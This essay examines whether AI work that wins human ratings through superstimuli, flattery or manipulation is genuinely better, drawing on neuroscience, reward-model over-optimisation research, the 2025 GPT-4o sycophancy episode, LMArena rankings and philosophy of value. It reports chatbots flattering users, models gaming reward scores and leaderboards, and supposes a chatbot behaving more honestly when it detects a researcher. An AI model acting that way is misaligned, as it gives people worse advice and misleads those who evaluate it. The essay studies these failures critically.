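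In *It Don't Mean a Thing If It Ain't Got That Swing*, the cognitive scientist Bruce Mangan points out that Vermeer's paintings move people without any such distortion, and that distorting an image, as a fun-house mirror does, doesn't usually make it art. These objections seem decisive against the slogan, though the weaker claim that exaggeration is one of an artist's techniques is probably true. Ramachandran and Hirstein concede that their principles can't separate tacky tourist art from real art, which is what people want a judge of taste to do.

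### Images tuned to brain cells

Tinbergen found the red rod by testing models by hand. Computers can now automate this kind of search, and in 2019 two teams used them to find superstimuli for cells in monkeys' brains.

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that evolved images to excite visual neurons in monkeys. A computer showed a monkey 40 abstract textures for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded how strongly a cell fired. The computer kept the ten images that excited the cell most, made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes that generated the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds. The images came to excite the cells more in 45 of 46 experiments. Responses to the best evolved image and the best natural one differed measurably in 25 of the 46, and the evolved image drew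 the stronger response in 24 of those.

Most of the winning images didn't look like anything in the world. Among 2,550 natural pictures, one cell responded most strongly to monkeys' faces and bodies. The search produced a brown shape topped by a small pinkish patch with dark spots, which excited the cell more than any photograph of a monkey.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) built a computer model of the monkey's visual system, used it to calculate which images should excite particular groups of cells, and then showed those images to monkeys. Most of the groups fired faster than they did for any of the natural images tested.

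The evidence from people is weaker. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, scanned six people while they looked at pictures chosen or generated to excite brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and written words. The generated pictures didn't excite any of the three target areas more than the best photographs, which a model had picked from 72,000. They excited the word area less, probably because the image generator couldn't produce readable text. They had a stronger effect than the photographs only in two related areas, one for faces and one for bodies. The researchers had set the generator to stay close to realistic pictures, so loosening that limit might have produced stronger responses.

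In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did let the images become strange. In brain scans, several of the targeted areas responded more to images made for them than to images made for other areas. But Shinkle and Lescroart didn't compare these responses with responses to natural photographs, so we can't tell whether the images were superstimuli.

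The largest figure comes from *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which optimised an image against a model that predicts brain scans. The model predicted that the image would excite the face area about four times as much as a portrait photograph. The study used only one such photograph and did not scan anyone to test the prediction. The colour version of the image also contained fine texture that raised the prediction without making the image look more like a face, so some of the gain may come from errors in the model. *NeuroVolve* (2025) also relies on predicted responses.

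None of this research measured whether anyone liked the images. An image that strongly excites the face area could still be ugly, and the monkeys in Ponce and colleagues' study only looked at a screen and did not choose which images they preferred.

### Faces that look more real than real ones

AI-generated faces are a closer example, because people judged them directly. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 223 people to rate the trustworthiness of faces on a seven-point scale. Faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020, averaged 4.82, and photographs of real people averaged 4.48. Another group tried to tell the two apart and was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

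Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found that people could do worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. Participants saw only white faces and judged 66% of the AI-generated ones to be human, compared with 51% of the real ones. The researchers suggest that the generator was particularly good at making white faces because they dominated its training data.

However, these faces don't seem to work like the red rod, which succeeded by being far outside the normal range. Both teams explain the results partly by how average the AI faces looked, and people tend to find average faces familiar and trustworthy. The trust gap was also only a third of a point, and it compares typical AI faces with typical real ones. The most trustworthy-looking person in a large crowd might well be rated more trustworthy than any of the AI faces.

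No experiment has shown that a poem, a picture or a comforting reply is a superstimulus for the people who judge it. Winning a blind test doesn't show this, because a work can also win by being good. Researchers would need to increase one feature, such as sentimentality, in steps past anything found in human work. If approval kept rising until it passed that of the best human work, the comparison with gull chicks would be fair. A peak within the human range would mean that people, unlike the chicks, stop responding more strongly as the feature is exaggerated.

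### When the score stops tracking quality

Optimising for approval can go wrong even without a superstimulus. A rating is usually an imperfect measure of what it stands for, and the harder a maker optimises for it, the more the imperfections matter. AI researchers call this over-optimisation.

Suppose the ratings of an AI's drafts correlate at 0.5 with their quality, judged by the standard the raters would endorse on reflection. The highest-rated of 100 drafts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in rating, but only about 1.25 above average in quality. The rest of its lead in ratings comes from features that please raters without making the work better.

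In this example, selecting from more drafts always raises quality a little. The highest-rated of 10,000 drafts would be 3.85 standard deviations above average in rating and 1.9 above average in quality. For quality to fall, some drafts must have high ratings for a bad reason.

Now suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains a trick, perhaps shameless flattery, that raises its rating by 5 standard deviations and lowers its quality by 2. The average results for the chosen draft are then:

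| Drafts to choose from | Rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | −1.2 |

Usually none of 100 drafts uses the trick, but at least one of 10,000 almost always does, and it almost always gets the highest rating. Anyone looking only at the ratings would see steady improvement as the number of drafts grows.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the same effect in real systems in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and, with enough optimisation,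 fell.

Two simple formulas fitted the true score well. Let d be the distance between the optimised system and the original, which they defined as the square root of a standard measure of how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. Then:

best-of-n selection: true gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α is how quickly optimisation improves the true score at the start, and β is how quickly the scorer's errors reduce that benefit. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The true score peaked higher with larger reward models and with ones trained on more verdicts.

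Picking the best of several drafts is a fairly safe way to optimise because it doesn't move the system's output far from where it started. Measured as the square root of KL divergence, the distance is about 1.9 when choosing among 100 drafts and only 2.9 when choosing among 10,000. Training can move the system much further, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

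Gao and colleagues' "true" judge was a model, but an earlier OpenAI experiment had used people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. People preferred the summaries after a little of this training but disliked them after too much, even though the reward model rated them as excellent.

Later research found the same rise and fall in other methods, and only partial fixes. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw it in training that skips the separate reward model and learns directly from people's choices. Coste and colleagues (2023) nearly eliminated the fall in best-of-n selection by using several reward models and giving more weight to the lower scores. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that the reward models in a group can all make the same mistakes, and adding more models doesn't help when they do.

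### Pictures that refuse to be ugly

Image generators are one example. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) scored famous paintings with a reward model for images. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and a flower study by Renoir scored 8.44, while typical polished AI images can score between 10 and 15.

They then asked image generators for deliberately unattractive pictures, such as a gloomy street with a barely visible bus. Generators tuned for beauty tended to produce something attractive anyway, and the reward model gave higher scores to pretty pictures that ignored the request. When a user wanted a blurry, badly lit tower, a conventional picture of a tower scored 11.56, while the picture that matched the request scored 0.17.

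These scores are predictions, and a typical viewer might actually prefer a glossy landscape to *The Scream*. But training on average approval made the generator worse for someone who asked for a gloomy picture. That is harder to excuse, because she is surely the right judge of whether she got one.

The forum essay *Slop and Beauty and Infinite Power* argues that work gets worse as the feedback loop between maker and audience gets shorter and stronger. Its examples range from Goya, who painted *Saturn Devouring His Son* at home and showed it to nobody, to a recommendation algorithm connected directly to an image generator. This is partly right, but Dickens wrote good novels while publishing them in instalments and watching the sales. A short loop probably does most harm when the audience's immediate reaction is the only thing that guides the maker.

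### The flattering chatbot

In the summary experiment, the reward model's scores rose while people's approval fell. A test with human judges would catch that, but a problem is harder to notice when people's approval keeps rising while the work gets worse for them. The clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and endorsing worrying decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said in May that it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

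OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and had no specific test for sycophancy. So users' ratings helped cause the problem and also helped the update pass.

Experiments suggest that people rate flattery highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace than those who received advice that challenged them. The sycophantic-advice group also rated the advice as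 better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

Rathje and colleagues (2025) found similar results with politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more. They also saw it as unbiased and the disagreeable one as very biased, although both were following instructions to take a side.

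These experiments measured opinions and intentions shortly afterwards, not whether anyone lost a friend. They also don't show that agreeing with someone is bad, since people are sometimes right and may need to hear it. But participants in the first experiment gave higher ratings to advice that made them less likely to repair a relationship, and many of them would presumably not endorse those ratings later.

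Flattery may be the closest thing to a superstimulus that chatbots produce. A friend's approval is pleasant partly because friends don't always give it. People learned to enjoy praise from others who had their own opinions and limited patience, but a chatbot can agree every time. Some people still seem to resist flattery. Sun and Wang (2025) found that agreeing with users raised their trust in a chatbot with a neutral manner but lowered it when the chatbot was already friendly, apparently because the combination seemed fake. Nobody has compared sycophantic AI with a very skilled human flatterer.

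### Correcting the rankings

Milder versions of the problem affect the public rankings that developers use to advertise their models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that reward models use.

Visitors tend to vote for longer replies with more headings, bullet points and bold text. In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced a correction called style control. They added the differences in length and formatting to the formula:

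probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b × style difference))

The votes determine b along with the scores, so s_A and s_B now estimate how the models would do if their replies had the same length and formatting. Length had roughly ten times the effect of any formatting feature. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

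The correction for length and formatting could remove too much. Longer replies may win because they contain more useful information, and the formula can't separate that from a preference for length itself. Formatting can also make a reply easier to use. A better test would give voters the same answer in two layouts, or with and without padding, and measure how much the votes change.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and that most people couldn't download. Its replies were long, chatty and full of emojis, and it reached second place in the ranking. The version that Meta released to the public later entered at about 32nd, though the two may have differed in more than style.

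## Does winning by superstimulus or manipulation count as genuine superiority?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena really did vote for Meta's chatty model. Whether that made it better than the models it beat, or only better at getting votes, depends on what a maker has to do to succeed at a taste-graded task. There are three main positions:

- The response view: the task is to get a response, such as a high rating, a laugh or a donation, and nothing outside the response can overrule it. Whoever gets more of it has done better, by whatever means.
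- The ideal-judge view: ratings are fallible evidence of what people would approve of if they were well informed, attentive and unbiased, and the task is to earn that approval. A win that would vanish if the judges learned more or thought longer doesn't count.
- The purpose view: people set tasks for a reason, and the reason decides which ways of getting the response count. A tearful story that raises money for a charity is a success, but the same story may be a failure as literature.

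### A pill that makes everything a ten

Suppose a maker slips the judges a pill that makes them rate everything 10, even a shopping list. The maker's poem then outscores every poem the panel has read before, so on the response view it seems to be the best of them, even though the score is due to the pill.

People who hold the response view can answer that the pill produced the response, not the poem. They can make this precise with the concept of response-dependence, which the philosopher Mark Johnston named in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives his later definition. Roughly, a property is response-dependent if we can know just by thinking about the concept that a thing has the property exactly when it tends to produce a certain response to itself, in certain people under certain conditions. Philip Pettit's example is red, which is whatever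 property evokes red sensations in normal observers in normal circumstances.

Judges who have taken the pill are not normal observers, so their scores of ten don't count. A judge's indifference doesn't count either if the judge is ill or exhausted. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness or despair can leave people unmoved by things they still see are good.

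Even if readers approve of all and only the good poems, we can still ask whether their approval explains the goodness or the goodness explains their approval. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love whatever is pious. Euthyphro thinks an action is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks they love it because it is pious. Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast, and he argues that Euthyphro's order of explanation holds for colour and Socrates' for shape.

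When a normal, attentive person looks at something in good light, her verdict settles whether it is red. Wright specifies the light found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. Shape is different, because a tabletop can look square to everyone and still turn out not to be when measured with a ruler. Chess and formal proofs are like shape in this respect. On the response view, a poem's quality is like color, because the verdicts of suitable readers under suitable conditions settle whether it is good.

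A variant of the pill example is harder to deal with. Suppose the maker prints its poem in ink that gives off a harmless vapour, which makes anyone who opens the book feel delighted with the page. The judges were normal when they sat down, the light is good, and the page itself produces the delight. The page may well be delightful, but the poem isn't good, because any other words in the same ink would have delighted them just as much. Calling the judges abnormal because of the vapour wouldn't solve the problem, since any poem that moves them also makes them briefly abnormal.

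The response view therefore has to add that the words must produce the response. This condition would not rule out a verbal superstimulus, a string of words that delights people as reliably as the ink did. It also allows flattery, which works on normal people in ordinary conditions. So a careful version of the response view excludes the pill but still accepts most of the wins that worry people.

Fitting attitude theorists think a valuable thing has to merit a response, not just produce it, and their favourite examples resemble the pill. Gerald Lang discusses a case where an evil demon threatens to punish us severely unless we value a saucer of mud for its own sake. The threat seems to give us a reason to value the mud, but it doesn't make the mud any better.

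The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* describes one reply, which is that a threat to punish us unless we value something gives us a reason only to get ourselves to value it. Similarly, a judge who will earn £100 for loving a poem has a good reason to take a pill that makes them love it, but still has no reason to think the poem is good.

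This seems right about bribes and demons. But Jeremy Randel Koons points out that "merits" is a normative term, so an account built on it doesn't reduce value to facts about how people react. The account also doesn't help with the hard case, where someone who loves the verbal superstimulus says that it merits her love and a critic disagrees.

### The judge nobody has met

The ideal-judge view gives a way to decide what merits approval without simply asserting it. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He adds that this leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

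The pill shows why the second question matters. If everyone took it and the effect were permanent, "we" would value shopping lists. Lewis writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that "it comes too close for comfort". We avoid the problem if "we" means people as they are now, before any pill. But then our grandchildren's verdicts don't count either if their tastes change for some reason other than better information, and they may find that hard to accept.

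The best-known ideal judge is the omniscient "ideal observer" that Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth was writing about ethics, but Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, says that similar theories of beauty are common and that the arguments carry over to them.

David Enoch objected in 2005 that philosophers have no honest motive for the idealisation. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to clean your watch and change the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, which might be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, if approval makes a poem good, there should be no reason to replace the actual judges with better ones. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise because they already believe in right answers and want their theory to match them. A critic who is sure that Sylvia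 Plath is better than GPT-3.5 may be tempted to do the same, adding qualifications to the ideal judge until that judge prefers Plath.

Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a good answer, although it defends a theory of what is good for a person, not a theory of art. Suppose you want to find out which ice cream you like best. You might clear your palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that toothpaste isn't spoiling the first taste. These steps give you an accurate idea of what each flavour is like without assuming that one is correct or requiring the person running the test to know which should win. Sobel also points out that someone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a judge whose preferences are so hard to work out.

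Sobel's reason for idealising supports some improvements to a judge but not others. It supports a second reading, or a note explaining an obscure line, because both show the reader what the poem is like. It doesn't obviously support requiring the judge to have studied for ten years or to dislike clichés. It also doesn't support making the judge omniscient, because a reader who already knows who the murderer is can't find out what it is like to wonder, so she is badly placed to judge a detective story.

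Wright adds two useful rules for the conditions under which judgments count. The conditions mustn't amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly", since any verdict would then be right by definition. They also mustn't presuppose facts about the quality being judged, so nobody can require that the judge have good taste. A test that followed both rules would state in advance conditions that an organiser could check, such as two readings and a good night's sleep.

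A second objection is that nobody can observe the ideal judge. Linda Zagzebski doubts that we can imagine what an omniscient being would feel. Kawall replies that we only have to predict how the judge would react. We can predict what a bat will do without having its sonar, and our predictions can be reliable without being certain. For example, an ideal observer might conceivably judge a white lie by the weather on a distant planet, but we have no reason to expect it.

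Predicting how an ideal judge would react works well for Kawall's example of torture, because almost everyone would predict the same reaction. It works less well for poems, because a lover of rhyme will predict that the ideal judge loves rhyme, and no result can prove her wrong. A more useful approach is to improve real judges in one respect at a time and see whether they change their minds.

### Success at what?

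On the purpose view, the same method can be fair in one task and unfair in another, which seems to match ordinary practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) suggests that there may be nothing wrong with playing on an audience's emotions in a play, or with misdirection in a game. A director who terrifies an audience with a sudden scream has done her job, but a surgeon who terrified a patient into signing a consent form would not have done his, even if the patient signed more quickly.

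A donor's later view matters even in fundraising, which looks like the easiest case for counting any win because the charity can count the money. Suppose a pushy fundraiser signs up 100 people at £10 a month, and 60 cancel after the first payment. A patient one signs up 60, and 10 cancel at the same point. After a month, the pushy fundraiser has raised £1,000 and the patient one £600. After a year, the totals are £5,400 and £6,100. So a charity that grades its fundraisers by money alone still has a reason to ask whether donors regret giving.

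The purpose view has more difficulty when people disagree about the purpose. A campaign uses a chatbot to win votes, but the voter who talks to it may want help deciding how to vote. One person wants a comforting reply to make the evening bearable, and another wants it to come from somebody who cares. Poetry may be the worst case, since poets and readers have never agreed on what it is for. *Made by and for humans?* (Arielli, 2024) argues that aesthetic judgment has no single "ground truth", or set of correct answers to train or test a system against, and that a person's taste changes over time. An enthusiast could therefore pick the purpose after seeing the result, just as they could pick the judges.

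A reasonable rule is to assess a win against the judge's purpose in reading, listening or asking. If the judge's taste is the standard, her purpose is part of that standard. A reader who wanted consolation from a poem and one who wanted a puzzle can each say whether they got it, even though the rule doesn't settle what poetry is for.

In the case of the chatbot and the voter, the rule produces two grades, because the campaign chose the score and the voter only supplies it. The chatbot can be excellent at winning votes and bad at helping people decide. Those grades are consistent as long as nobody reports success at winning votes as success at helping people decide.

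With this rule, the purpose view seems the most defensible of the three. But it still partly depends on the ideal-judge view, because people can be mistaken about whether they got what they came for. For example, a patient who wants honest advice but gets flattery may go home satisfied.

### What makes influence manipulative

Critics often discount a win by saying the maker manipulated the judge. *The Ethics of Manipulation* groups most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families, each of which has counterexamples.

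On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, which it probably doesn't. But this account leaves out guilt trips and exaggeration, which give people something to think about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a less demanding version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits many tricks of online design but not nagging, which is obvious to the person being nagged.

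On another account, manipulation is trickery. Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. The result might be a false belief, too much attention to something trivial, or guilt about nothing. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but rejects it. One difficulty is that people can be manipulated through peer pressure or charm without being tricked.

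The remaining family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. For example, a patient might take a drug because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. In 2025, Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgment.

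A superstimulus need not fit any of these. Suppose a gallery hangs a picture that a computer has tuned to excite the visual system, beside a notice explaining exactly how. A visitor reads the notice, looks at the picture and loves it. Nobody has hidden anything from her, told her anything false or stopped her from leaving. Her pleasure doesn't come from reasoning, but neither does pleasure in a sunset. A critic could say she enjoys the picture more than it deserves, which would count as a faulty emotion on Noggle's earlier account. But the critic would first have to know how much enjoyment the picture deserves, which is the question in dispute.

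Superstimuli can involve less trickery than the gull chick example suggests. Chicks evolved to peck in order to get food, and a chick that pecks at a painted rod gets none. The gallery visitor, however, got what she wanted, which was something good to look at.

Some newer accounts come closer. Noggle's idea of acting against one's better judgment would apply if she kept looking long after she wanted to go home. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals any reason for people to do or feel what he wants. This may fit AI better than the older accounts, because a system trained on ratings needn't intend to trick anyone. But it also seems to cover a songwriter trying to write a catchy tune, unless catchiness is itself a reason to enjoy a tune.

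Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation can be strictly defined and thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism links the cases. An image that a computer evolved to make brain cells fire fits that metaphor almost perfectly. But Cohen also argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. Calling a picture manipulative in his sense therefore wouldn't show that its win was worthless.

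### Four tests for a win

Anne Barnhill suggests that it often matters less whether an influence is manipulation than which feature of it people object to. That is good advice here, because each main objection suggests a test:

- Disclosure: do the judges still prefer the work once they know how it got its effect? This deals with hidden influence.
- Information: do they still prefer it once they have the relevant facts, such as which of a speaker's claims were false? This deals with trickery.
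- Reflection: do they still prefer it after a second look and some time to think? This deals with influence that works only before people start thinking.
- Their own wish: do they want something to move them in this way? This deals with weakness of will, and it brings in the judge's purpose.

Pressure is easier to remove, by letting judges answer in private.

Researchers could run the first three tests with ordinary methods. Suppose an AI's work wins 62% of blind comparisons. They tell half the judges how each work achieves its effect and later ask all the judges to choose again. If the AI wins 51% among the informed judges and 61% among the others, the disclosure has removed almost all of its lead. The uninformed group is needed for comparison because people also change their minds for no particular reason.

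The disclosure should describe the method, not just say that an AI was involved. An AI label lowers ratings of many kinds of work, including good work, so a drop might show only that people dislike AI. Judges should also learn the methods behind both works, because a human poet's tricks can sound just as calculating when listed.

The work has to stay the same while judges reconsider it, and an example from Wright's discussion of colour shows why. A red chameleon sits in the dark on a green carpet. We need light to judge its colour, but when the light comes on it turns green, so we don't judge the colour we wanted to know. A chatbot that writes more honestly when it detects a researcher would cause the same problem, so the judges should reconsider the original reply, not a new one.

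A win can fail a test and still deserve to count. A conjuring trick loses its wonder as soon as the audience learns how it works, so it fails the disclosure test badly. But people buy tickets because they want to be fooled, and most would say afterwards that it was a good trick. Explaining a joke also spoils the laugh without showing that the joke was bad. The tests should therefore measure whether judges still endorse their verdict, since the feeling may not come back. The conjuring trick also shows that the fourth test, which concerns what the judge wanted, determines how much a failure on the others matters.

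Wanting an effect isn't enough, though. Someone might happily take the pill before a dull poetry reading and enjoy the evening, but the poems would be no better. A response that a shopping list would have produced equally well doesn't count as a win, so before applying any of the tests, we need to check that the response depends on the work.

### The easy poem and the flattering reply

An easy poem that beats a difficult one would probably pass the disclosure test, because few readers would feel cheated to learn that the poet had used regular rhyme and plain statements. The information test is harder to pass, because readers who get a page of notes with the Plath poem may like it more. If they still prefer the easy poem, nobody can say that they simply missed the point of the Plath.

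Readers may also like an easy poem less on reflection. Arielli thinks, as Hume did, that easy work can please at first and become dull later. That is plausible, but some people reread the same comforting verses for decades. If a reader wants comfort and still prefers the easy poem after the notes and a second reading, the win is real, even if critics find the poem boring. This is less certain for readers who don't have a settled idea of what they want from poetry, which probably describes most volunteers in an online experiment.

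Flattery does much worse when the person wanted advice. Praise is informative only if the speaker might have withheld it. Suppose half of your plans are good, and a frank friend praises 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. When she praises a plan, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 75%. Praise from a chatbot that praises everything leaves the chance at 50%. If you learned this about your chatbot, you would have no reason to feel surer of the plan, so any confidence you gained from its praise depended on your not knowing.

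Reading what the same chatbot told the other person in the quarrel could make the disclosure memorable for her. If it took his side just as warmly, she would probably withdraw her high rating.

Some people like flattery even when they recognise it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people saw eleven situations, each with a neutral chatbot reply and one that used a manipulative or deceptive tactic. Tactics counted whether or not anyone had designed them, which avoids guessing whether a model intended them. Participants often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. When they recognised a tactic as deceptive, most resisted it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it felt comforting, convenient or entertaining. With only 34 participants, the proportions don't mean much.

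If someone asks to be cheered up before an interview, the reply that cheers her up most is the best one by her standard, and the only reservation is that she shouldn't treat it as an assessment of her chances. But many people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel want both comfort and advice, and a flattering reply comforts them but gives them worse advice. The tests provide no way to weigh comfort against advice, and the person may not know how to weigh them either.

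### The volume of claims and the tuned picture

The AI in the policy debates seemed to win by making more claims, accurate or not, and the experiments couldn't show why that worked. A change of mind caused by one true claim should survive all four tests, but one caused by the number of claims should disappear when the listener learns that the AI would have made just as many for the other side.

Correcting the false claims would separate these cases better than waiting does. Most of the AI's effect on opinion had faded within ten months, but so had most of the human persuaders' effect. People also forget good arguments, so fading doesn't show that they reconsidered. A researcher could instead send each listener a list of her partner's false claims the next day and ask for her rating again. Another group could get the same number of corrections on topics that didn't come up in the conversation,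 in case any list of errors makes people suspicious.

Hardly anyone would say they want claims to persuade them whether or not the claims are true, so a persuader that ignores accuracy almost always fails the fourth test. It also closely fits Klenk's description of negligence. A campaign can still count every vote it gains this way, so the AI is the better persuader by the campaign's standard. The listener's standard credits the AI only with the change in opinion that remains after the corrections, and nobody knows how large that is.

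A picture tuned to the visual system has the best chance of counting as genuinely superior, if somebody makes one that people like. Learning how it works probably wouldn't spoil the effect, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you measure them. The picture also makes no claims that could be false. Plenty of people want this kind of effect, and they still go to galleries to see the black and white patterns Bridget Riley painted in the 1960s, which seem to shimmer and bend. If an AI picture dazzled those visitors more than any of Riley's, and still did after a month on the wall, we would have no good reason to deny that it was better at dazzling people. But a visitor who wanted a picture to tell her something about another person's life could fairly object that this one wasn't made to do that.

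The fourth test is hardest to apply when the work changes what people want. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot every day for a year may sincerely say she wants flattery, and the chatbot may be the reason. Asking her before she starts would avoid this influence, but people are poor judges of things they have never tried. Sobel gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it.

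A strong new stimulus could easily both show a person what it is like, as the pineapple does, and change her tastes, as the pill does. Her wish afterwards would then come partly from what she learned and partly from how the exposure changed her, and none of the four tests can measure how much each contributed.

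## Could a work be better than its judges can tell?

A work can be better than its first judges think. When the painter Gustave Caillebotte died in 1894, he left the French state at least 73 pictures, mostly by Impressionist friends such as Monet, Renoir and Cézanne. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential official painter, reportedly said that for the state "to accept such filth would be a blot on morality". After years of negotiation, partly over where to hang the pictures, the state took 38 and turned down the rest (Cutting, 2003). One of the 38 was Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette*, now almost certainly the most reproduced Impressionist painting.

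A later verdict isn't better just because it is later. Even if taste changes without improving, each generation will think the one before it was mistaken.

The best reason to prefer the later verdict here is that people can explain what the early critics missed. According to the National Gallery of Art (2025), the loose brushwork and unmixed colours made critics think the paintings were unfinished studies. Someone who learns that Monet was trying to catch the light at a particular moment can look again and see what the loose strokes are for. She can still see everything the hostile critic saw, including the lack of finish, so she has lost nothing by learning this.

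An AI poem that readers dislike is still much more likely to be bad than to be a neglected masterpiece. We remember the rejected works that people later admired, but far more were rejected and forgotten.

### The test of time

Hume proposed telling lasting merit from fashion by whether a work keeps pleasing people in different times and places. He observed that Homer had been admired in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and was still admired in Paris and London, despite all the changes in religion, government and language. He thought authority or prejudice might make a bad poet popular for a while, but the popularity would not last or spread.

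The test works because judges who live at the same time share biases. Suppose that quality accounts for half the variation between works in one generation's average ratings, and the fashion of the day accounts for the other half. Adding more voters from that generation won't change the split, because they share the same fashion. Averaging over ten generations with unrelated fashions cuts the contribution of fashion to a tenth of its original size, so quality then accounts for 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the variation.

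But fashions are related, because schools and museums pass on to each generation the works that the last one admired. Some of Homer's survival may therefore be due to teachers. The test also can't be used on recent AI work, which would need about a century to pass it.

### Work that sets a new rule

Immanuel Kant gave a reason why the first judges might do badly with the most original work. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he argued that genius gives art a new rule instead of following existing ones. Other artists learn from the work, and people then use it as a standard for judging. Until they do, judges have only the old rules, which the new work may break.

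Kant saw that a work of genius has to do more than break rules, since there can also be "original nonsense". It must also be exemplary, meaning that others can take it as a model. A panel that reads each poem once can't easily tell genius from original nonsense, because the difference depends partly on what other poets later manage to do with the poem.

His theory leaves it unclear whether the first judges made a mistake. The poem may already have been good and they failed to notice, or they may have correctly applied the only standard available, and the poem became good when that standard changed. The poem was better than its judges could tell only in the first case. The Impressionist case looks more like the first, because in 1876 anyone willing to look could have seen the light in the pictures.

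In preference training, a reward model fitted to past verdicts would probably give a low score to a poem that changes how poetry is judged, and so steer the AI away from writing more like it. An AI might still be able to write such a poem, but training it to please today's readers seems a poor way to get one.

### Familiarity or quality?

Perhaps people came to admire the Impressionists simply because they kept seeing their paintings. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they don't remember doing so.

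Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested this by pairing 66 pictures from Caillebotte's collection with similar ones by the same artists. He and an assistant searched Cornell's libraries and found the 132 pictures reproduced 4,232 times in 980 books. Adults tended to prefer whichever picture of a pair appeared more often, though in the main study they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, showed no such preference.

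He then tried to change students' taste. Over 21 lectures, he showed them the less-reproduced picture of each pair four times and the better-known one once, for about two seconds each and without comment. Afterward, they preferred the better-known picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for students in an earlier class.

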